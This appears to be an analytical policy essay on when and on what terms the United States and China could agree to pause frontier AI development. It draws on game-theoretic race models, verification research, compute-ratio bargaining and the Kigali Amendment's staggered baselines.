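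In one example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. Each firm's profit then grows at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both keep pace with safety. When the risk from racing, averaged into a single constant rate, is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a slower pace if they start level. When it is above 1, racing regardless of risk is no longer an equilibrium, but a slower pace still is.

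As in the simpler rule, the firms compare the risk of disaster with the proportional growth they would give up. But between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or slow down together. Both would prefer to slow down, yet each will race if it expects the other to. Two governments could therefore both think the risk justifies a freeze and still not get one.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that a leading firm sometimes does best to race a little further and then pause while its rival catches up. This gives some support to extending the American lead first, but only if the United States then pauses. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

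### How much time a state has to answer cheating

Waiting can also change whether an agreement would last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from November, studies how long two countries could keep up a voluntary pause in frontier AI development. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote it partly to test agreements such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, whose pause would last five years.

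In his main example, one country is six months ahead. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes longer than six months to catch up. In a simplified version where the follower's own research speed is constant, the time it needs is

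T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research. Gan sets the numbers in his full model so that catching up takes 12 months, based on a judgment by the AI Futures Project.

During the pause, both countries stop research that would make AI more capable, but they keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. Although the visible gap between their models stays the same, a follower that cheats later has more chips and can catch up faster. It would need 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. This catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time it has to act before a secret breach becomes decisive.

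Gan then asks whether the two countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring. He assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and would get half the control if both paused or both raced. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting development costs, the payoffs to each country are:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
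|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors detect the breach in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Suppose inspectors detect secret programmes at an average rate of m a month, and the response window is w months. Cheating doesn't pay if

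m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w.

Monitoring at a rate of m per month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and pausing is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. Both conditions hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after month 18.9, so the two countries could not sustain cooperation beyond that date in this example.

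At the start, a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time is enough to deter it, because being caught does the cheater so much harm. But a government that wanted to be nearly certain of preventing a breach would have to pay much more.

The 18.9-month date is very sensitive to Gan's assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart development, the date comes earlier, at month 10.9. Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence and calls his calibration illustrative. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked the output himself.

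The example also assumes that the outcome is decided once a cheating follower overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader for a time, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The response window matters as much as he assumes only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it in a war.

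### What happens when compute is closer

Gan also varies how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research, while keeping the six-month gap. In his model, quadrupling a country's research compute only doubles its research capacity. The third column uses that relationship to convert research capacity into a compute ratio, assuming both countries use their chips equally well.

| Follower's own research relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Implied compute ratio | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
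|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 58 to 1 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 14 to 1 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 6 to 1 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 2 to 1 | 6.0 | Never |
| 1.00 | 0% | 1 to 1 | 4.4 | Never |

Today's estimates of the real ratio range from about 5:1 to about 14:1, mostly between the second and third rows. This isn't enough to conclude that an agreement signed today would last two to eight months, because Gan infers the first row's figure of 0.13 from an assumed catch-up time, not from data on Chinese chips, and China may not use its chips as productively as the United States does.

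The direction of the effect is more useful than the dates. A follower with more compute of its own can keep advancing when there is nothing left to copy, so the leader has less time to respond. If Beijing waited for the early breakthrough to bring the ratio down to about 2 to 1, it could get a much larger allowance in an agreement, but neither side could enforce that agreement by means both would accept. The United States would also lose, which gives Washington another reason to want an agreement before the ratio falls.

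This is an inference from Gan's results. He models how long a pause can last after it starts, not when two governments should start it, and he lets both countries keep adding chips. A freeze on total compute would stop the main process that shortens the response window, although hidden chips and better algorithms could still shorten it. But a freeze at parity would still leave too little time. By Gan's formulas, a follower with the leader's compute would catch up in about five months even if neither country's compute grew, less than the 6.9 months the example requires.

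Slowing the growth of China's compute would give Washington only a little more time. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion has a larger effect, lengthening it to 14.9 months, because the follower in his main example relies heavily on copying. If China is in a similar position, better security at American AI companies could give Washington more time to respond than tighter limits on chips. Chip limits would matter more against a follower that relied mainly on its own research.

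### Why parity could still help

Near parity might make both governments more willing to sign, as Goldstein and Salib's footrace suggests, even if it made the agreement harder to enforce. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. But in this model, nearly equal states are the most likely to end up racing each other, because each fears that the other will get there first. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the follower keeps going.

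Their formulas also show when both states could sustain a pause, assuming the winner takes everything and a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. Two equal states can do so if each thinks losing control of AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. A state with only a 10% chance of winning has to think losing control would be at least 3.7 times as bad, because a pause would leave it almost certain to lose.

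A weak follower might therefore refuse a pause that it would accept at parity, which is an argument for letting China catch up somewhat before negotiating. But Roussel and colleagues' model covers only a single decision and leaves out how to respond to cheating, where Gan finds that parity does the most damage. The two results conflict only if better verification can't make up for the shorter time to respond.

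### Would better verification be worth waiting for?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of further research. In one promising method, a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip could check what the chip is doing without revealing everything about the work. They think engineers could design and test one version of this processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

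In Gan's example, a two-year delay that halved the cost of monitoring would let cooperation last until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. It could also make an agreement possible between countries with equal compute, because the response window would need to be only about 3.4 months. But if the follower's own research rose from 0.13 to 0.27 of the leader's during the delay, that alone would make cooperation end at month 8.0 instead of month 18.9. The delay would also carry an 11% chance of disaster, assuming a risk of 5.8% a year.

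Waiting therefore makes sense only if verification improves faster than the two countries' compute converges. Verification may not improve steadily. Scher and Thiergart expect more efficient algorithms, and methods for spreading one training run over many sites, to make violations harder to detect.

Governments also don't have to postpone an agreement until better devices exist. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, and that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, including simple ones such as whistleblowers and sting operations. Early inspections would be more intrusive, though, and Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that this could be enough to prevent a deal. Gan leaves intrusiveness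 out of his model, which includes only the resources spent on monitoring. Waiting for better devices makes the most sense if governments would refuse to let inspectors in but would accept a sensor that revealed less.

### Would better evidence of danger be worth waiting for?

A government that doesn't know h could wait to find out. Most of the danger may also come later. Bostrom suggests that it would often be best to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He considers what would be best for people alive today, including those whom better medicine might save, and not how a government should deal with a rival.

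Gan's scenario shows why this approach is risky. Racing at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, another figure from the AI Futures Project. Three-quarters of the cumulative risk comes in the last three months or so. The risk averages about 28% a year for the first 15 months, then more than 400% a year. If China's share were growing by 61% a year, it should wait through the first 15 months and sign before the risk jumps. It would have to recognise the right moment and finish negotiating almost at once.

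Signing earlier has its own problem in this scenario, because racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and the follower knows this. Gan finds that no amount of monitoring can then deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race would be safe enough for the leader to threaten one credibly. Cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4, when the response window becomes too short. In Gan's example, the threat becomes credible because of safety research done during the pause, so the result doesn't favour racing for another six months before pausing. It does suggest that two very frightened governments could have trouble enforcing an agreement at first.

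Better evidence could make an agreement less burdensome as well as easier to justify. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper on domestic regulation, that a guaranteed limit on risk has to hold even if safety research is as unproductive as regulators think it could be, so stronger evidence about its productivity would let them impose fewer restrictions. But much of this evidence can come from safety research and testing under an agreement, and evidence from accidents may come too late.

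### If leaders think there is almost no risk

All of this matters only if leaders believe a freeze would prevent a disaster. Roussel and colleagues note that governments act on their perception of the risk. The researchers think concern is growing, citing opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in late 2023. These are better evidence of public concern than of what Trump or Xi believes, and Trump refused to slow AI down in September 2026.

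If a government sets h to zero, the rule becomes the original timing model, and a state with a growing share should wait. But even a small perceived risk can be enough to make a leading state stop waiting. In the earlier case where American export controls hold, the American share grows by 2.9% in the first year, 1.1% in the second and 0.5% in the third. If Washington cared mainly about its share and put the removable risk at 1% a year, it should want to sign after about two years.

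## Can treaty terms make up for disagreement over the date?

A freeze at today's ratio is a bad deal for a state whose share is about to grow, unless it thinks waiting is very dangerous. But a treaty signed today could give China a larger share than it has now, so that China gets some of what it would gain by waiting and both countries avoid another year of racing. If both governments fear that year and have similar forecasts, this could settle most of the dispute over the date. It would help much less if they had different forecasts for China's factories or didn't trust each other to keep the agreement.

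### Ratios that both sides would prefer to waiting

In an illustrative example, both governments expect the ratio of American to Chinese compute to fall from 10:1 to 5:1 in a year. Waiting carries a 10% risk of losing everything, and signing now removes that risk. To keep the sums simple, the example ignores what each side earns from its compute during the year.

If the United States waits, it has a 90% chance of holding 83.3% of the combined compute, which is worth as much as a guaranteed 75%, so it should accept any share of 75% or more now. China has a 90% chance of holding 16.7%, which is worth as much as a guaranteed 15%, so it should accept any American share of 85% or less.

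| Ratio fixed now | American share | Better than waiting for the United States? | Better than waiting for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | Yes | No |
| 5.7 to 1 | 85% | Yes | About equal |
| 5 to 1 | 83.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | Equal | Yes |
| 2 to 1 | 66.7% | No | Yes |

Both countries would prefer a freeze at any ratio between 3 to 1 and about 5.7 to 1 over waiting. An obvious choice is 5 to 1, because each would get the share it expected anyway, without the risk of waiting. Today's ratio would leave China with a 9.1% share, so China would accept it only if that risk were at least 45%.

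The larger the risk, the more room the two countries have to bargain. If p is the risk and s is the American share that both expect, the United States needs at least (1 − p)s and China needs at least (1 − p)(1 − s). Together they need 1 − p, which leaves p to divide between them. They would have 10 percentage points to divide if the risk were 10%, and 2 if it were 2%.

### Why the bargain can still fail

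The two governments may forecast different ratios. If Washington expects export controls to hold the ratio at 10 to 1 while Beijing expects it to fall to 3 to 1, then with the same risk of p = 10%, Washington wants at least 81.8% of the compute and Beijing wants at least 22.5%, which add up to more than 100%. In general, no ratio works if the two sides' expected shares add up to more than 1/(1 − p), or 111% in this case. Smaller disagreements needn't prevent a deal. If Beijing expected 5 to 1 instead, any ratio between 4.5 and 5.7 to 1 would still suit both.

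Either side could also hide chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors under its Plan A could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a cheating state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the rest. Hiding 1.5% of a country's chips would barely change the ratio. Hidden progress in chipmaking would be more serious, because a country that had secretly solved its production problems could sign at 5 to 1 and quickly build far more chips if the agreement collapsed.

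Even an honest forecast doesn't solve the commitment problem, since China could accept 5 to 1 now and demand 2 to 1 once its factories were stronger. Assuming that demand would come soon after signing, Washington should refuse the original deal if it thought China had more than a 50% chance of getting its way. According to Friedman, Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

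American politicians would also have to defend giving up part of a lead. Moving immediately from a ratio of 10 to 1 to one of 5 to 1 would require the United States to scrap half its chips or let China double its stock. Voters would see the concession at once, but the decline it avoided would only be a forecast. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Beijing might have to defend accepting too small a share. Japanese naval officers resented a limit of three-fifths, and China would be accepting one-fifth.

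### How the Kigali Amendment gave countries different dates

Climate negotiators faced a similar problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), planet-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Developing countries expected to need more cooling, but a limit based on their existing HFC use would have kept that use low. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, gave different groups of countries different baselines.

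The table gives the main terms from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. HCFCs are an older family of refrigerants that the Protocol already limited.

| | Most developed countries | Earlier developing group, including China | Later developing group, including India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years averaged for the HFC baseline | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
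| Added to the baseline | 15% of HCFC baseline | 65% of HCFC baseline | 65% of HCFC baseline |
| First limit | 90% of baseline from 2019 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Next limit | 60% from 2024 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

India's group, which also includes Pakistan, Iran and the Gulf states, got a baseline and freeze four years later than China's group, but its final cut has to be 85% instead of 80%. A compute treaty could similarly give the growing side more time now in exchange for stricter limits later.

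Developed countries agreed to pay for some of this in UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which accompanied the amendment. They promised enough additional money to offset developing countries' costs, including new equipment, patents, lost profits from closing factories and compensation for workers who lose their jobs, but the decision doesn't set a total. The arrangement also allowed more emissions, because China's group didn't have to freeze its HFC use until eight years after the agreement, and India's group got twelve. UNEP cites a projection that annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment, so even late limits could prevent a lot of warming.

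A country can't get a later baseline by joining late. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* lists Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among that year's new members, and notes that a country's schedule doesn't depend on when it joins. From 2033, members are also due to stop trading HFCs with countries outside the agreement, if enough governments ratify it.

Washington and Beijing could copy the fixed schedule by agreeing at the start of talks which year's chips will count toward the ratio, no matter when they sign. Neither side could then improve its ratio by stalling. But China would have to accept this before it had gained anything from the talks, and with only two parties, a country that refuses doesn't risk being left out of an agreement, because there can be none without it.

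Kigali was also easier because a country that uses more refrigerant doesn't gain military power over its neighbours. A later baseline for China would have to come with a maximum level of compute. If the United States stopped at 10 units of compute while China went from 1 to 4 before its baseline year, the ratio would be 2.5 to 1, which is worse for Washington than the result of waiting in the earlier example.

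### The rush to build before a baseline

When governments agreed on the Kigali baselines in 2016, the years that would count for China and India were still in the future. Each extra tonne of HFCs used in one of those years would raise the baseline by a third of a tonne, and the higher baseline would apply for decades. This gave countries a reason to use more, although it doesn't prove that any of them did.

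Compute has the same problem. Suppose the two sides announce that their stocks on 31 December will set their allowances, and they expect to have 10 and 2 units by then. If each rushes to install a quarter more, they reach 12.5 and 2.5. The ratio is still 5 to 1, but the agreement now permits 15 units in total instead of 12. Both sides have bought extra chips without improving their relative position, and have sped up the race they wanted to slow.

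A baseline in the past avoids this. The years used for most developed countries under Kigali, 2011 to 2013, were already over when negotiators chose them, so nobody could raise the baseline by using more HFCs. But a past baseline for chips would be vulnerable to false records. Inspectors can count the chips in a building today, but would need invoices, customs data and company accounts to establish how many were there two years ago. Beijing might volunteer evidence of smuggled chips, since each one would increase its allowance.

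Averaging the baseline over several years also helps, but less for chips than for gases. With a three-year average, a chip installed in the last year raises the baseline by at most a third of a chip. But a chip installed before the three years begin counts in full if it stays in use, so governments would still rush to install chips early if they knew the years in advance.

Under another Kigali safeguard, donors won't pay to convert factory capacity added after 1 January 2020 in China's group, or after 1 January 2024 in India's. A country that expanded in its baseline years could get a larger allowance but would have to pay more of the later cost of cutting back. A compute treaty could similarly deny financial help or access to American chips to data centres built after a set date.

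The cleanest solution would be to measure the compute ratio at a past date and negotiate the concession separately. If the past ratio were 10 to 1, the treaty could double China's allowance, making the ratio 5 to 1. Because the date would already have passed, neither side could improve its allowance by buying more chips before signing.

### Scheduled ratios and growth allowances

A treaty could also change the ratio gradually, so that the United States would not have to make the whole concession on the first day. For example, China's share could rise steadily from 9.1% to 16.7% over five years. The ratio would start at 10 to 1 and fall each year, to 8.4, 7.3, 6.3, 5.6 and finally 5 to 1. At a discount rate of 10%, this path is worth about as much to China as a constant 15.1% share, just above its minimum of 15% in the earlier example.

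Either government could exploit the schedule. Washington could benefit from the high early ratios and then withdraw, and Beijing could wait until it had reached 5 to 1 and then ask for a larger share. Small, frequent steps would limit what either could gain by cheating before the next one. The forecast behind the schedule could also be wrong. If China's factories turned out to face a lasting shortage, Washington would have given away a share that China could never have reached alone.

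Growth allowances work similarly, but they limit how fast each side can add chips instead of setting a ratio for each year. If China could triple its compute each year while the United States could double its own, a US lead of 10 to 1 would fall to 6.7 to 1 after one year and 4.4 to 1 after two. Equal percentage allowances would keep the ratio at 10 to 1, so they wouldn't settle the dispute over the date.

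A growth allowance can give countries a reason to grow faster. Under the decision accompanying the Kigali Amendment, an expert panel is to review whether growth above a certain threshold justifies a two-year delay to the HFC freeze that India's group faces in 2028. The review is due four or five years before the freeze, so a country near such a threshold has a reason to grow past it by then. The 65% addition to the baseline is harder to manipulate because countries calculate it from an HCFC baseline that an earlier agreement defined.

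Letting totals grow could also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that compute increases about a hundredfold by 2033 in the Plan A scenario, while the two countries hold back improvements in software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an uncontrolled acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, that acceleration would therefore be about 25 times as fast as at the start. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware and slowly improving software instead. In that case, raising China's share by reducing American compute would be safer than letting totals grow, though much harder to get through Congress.

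### Allowances tied to what China's factories make

The two countries would not need to agree on a forecast if a treaty tied China's allowance to what its factories produce. In the failed bargain above, Washington expected 10 to 1 and Beijing expected 3 to 1. The treaty could start at 10 to 1 and raise China's allowance as inspectors confirmed its output, up to a limit of 3 to 1. Washington would expect to keep 90.9% of their combined compute and Beijing would expect to reach 25%, so each would prefer the treaty to waiting.

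The disadvantage is that China would still have a reason to build factories as fast as possible. The race would also continue if China installed every new chip immediately, so inspectors might have to keep some chips in sealed storage. Washington could try to hold down China's output by refusing to supply parts for chipmaking machines, so the treaty would need to restrict new export controls during the years that count.

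Beijing could exaggerate its output by displaying a few excellent chips or making many poor ones. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who propose matching American exports to the quality of China's own chips, would exclude one-off prototypes by counting only chips that China can make in commercially relevant quantities. Testing random samples from the factories and weighting the chips by performance would keep poor ones from inflating the total.

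### Easing export controls in exchange for a cap

Washington could also sell China enough chips to reach its allowance. In return, China would accept a limit on its total compute and let inspectors check it. If the current ratio is 7 to 1, as estimated earlier, China would need about 820,000 more H100-equivalents to reach 5 to 1. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would cover almost three-quarters of that.

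Buying American chips would give Beijing a larger share of compute sooner than its own factories could, and American companies would earn money from the sales. But China could take the chips and then leave the agreement. The United States would lose less if it delivered the chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection. China would risk letting inspectors in and then having a new American president stop the deliveries, so it might want a third country to hold some of the chips in advance.

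Beijing may not value the chips enough. It has kept most H200s off the mainland, apparently to avoid depending on American suppliers. It might ask for chipmaking equipment instead, and Washington would find that concession harder to take back.

In October 2025 Trump and Xi reached a year-long trade truce. It covered tariffs and rare earths but did not change American controls on AI chips, according to *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025). The truce did not limit Chinese compute, so it is only weak evidence of what the United States would give up to get such a limit.

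### Review and expiry dates

A short freeze requires the growing side to give up less. If the ratio stayed at 10 to 1 for two years and then moved to 5 to 1, the agreement would be worth as much to China as a constant share of about 15.3%, at a discount rate of 10%. This is slightly better than waiting, but only if the two years are long enough to remove the danger. If the same 10% risk returned when the freeze ended, the agreement's value would fall to 13.9% and China would do better not to sign. The governments would therefore have to use the time for safety research or better inspections.

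Expiry also gives both sides a reason to prepare to race. They could stockpile chips in pieces, train engineers or build empty data centres before the treaty expires. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter suggests destroying many existing chips, the factories and the advanced lithography machines, and guesses that rebuilding and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years. That would make expiry less dangerous, but someone warns in reply that a secret stock of 100,000 chips might then give its owner a much larger advantage.

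A review date lets the parties correct a bad forecast without ending the agreement, but it also gives the stronger side a chance to demand more. The treaty could reduce this danger by stating what evidence would change the ratio and by how much, and by keeping the old ratio until both sides agreed on a new one. These rules would still fail if either side were willing to walk away. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down over the war in Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026.

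### Which of these terms AI proposals include

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that mostly avoids setting a compute ratio. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², with the same thresholds for every country. Existing chips could keep running under supervision. Since a country couldn't raise its training limit by buying more chips, it would have no reason to rush to buy them before a baseline date. The United States would still have more chips for serving customers, but it could no longer use them to train larger models than China could.

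The body of their proposal phases in the limits gradually, starting with transparency measures, and places export controls on countries that stay out. It doesn't offer China a rising share or a later baseline. The limits would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades, so there is no early expiry date to reassure a country that expects to grow.

Plan A would let the ratio change much more. Forethought reports that Plan A's scenario begins with 80% of the world's compute in the United States and 8% in China, and reaches 35% and 20% in 2040, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 1.75:1. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing the interview with Kokotajlo, describe a system of tradable compute allowances that limits economic growth to one doubling a year. A country that needed more compute could buy another's allowance, but a rich country could use this to recover its lead.

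Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres if the deal fails would discourage China from leaving to seek a better ratio, because the ratio would fall back to about 10 to 1. But Forethought argues that the threat might also discourage China from responding if the United States cheated, because destroying the data centres would reduce China's chance of winning the race that followed.

Plan A says much less about how the two governments would settle a disagreement. One critique of the AI Futures Project's plan is that it details how they would destroy each other's compute but includes no procedure for deciding what to allow before that point. Kokotajlo replies that case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better structure. In the interview he compares the deal to the constant contact between American and Soviet officials during the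 Second World War. Case-by-case bargaining might work for technical rules that change every month, but applying it to the ratio would reopen the most divisive question in the agreement whenever either government thought its position had improved.
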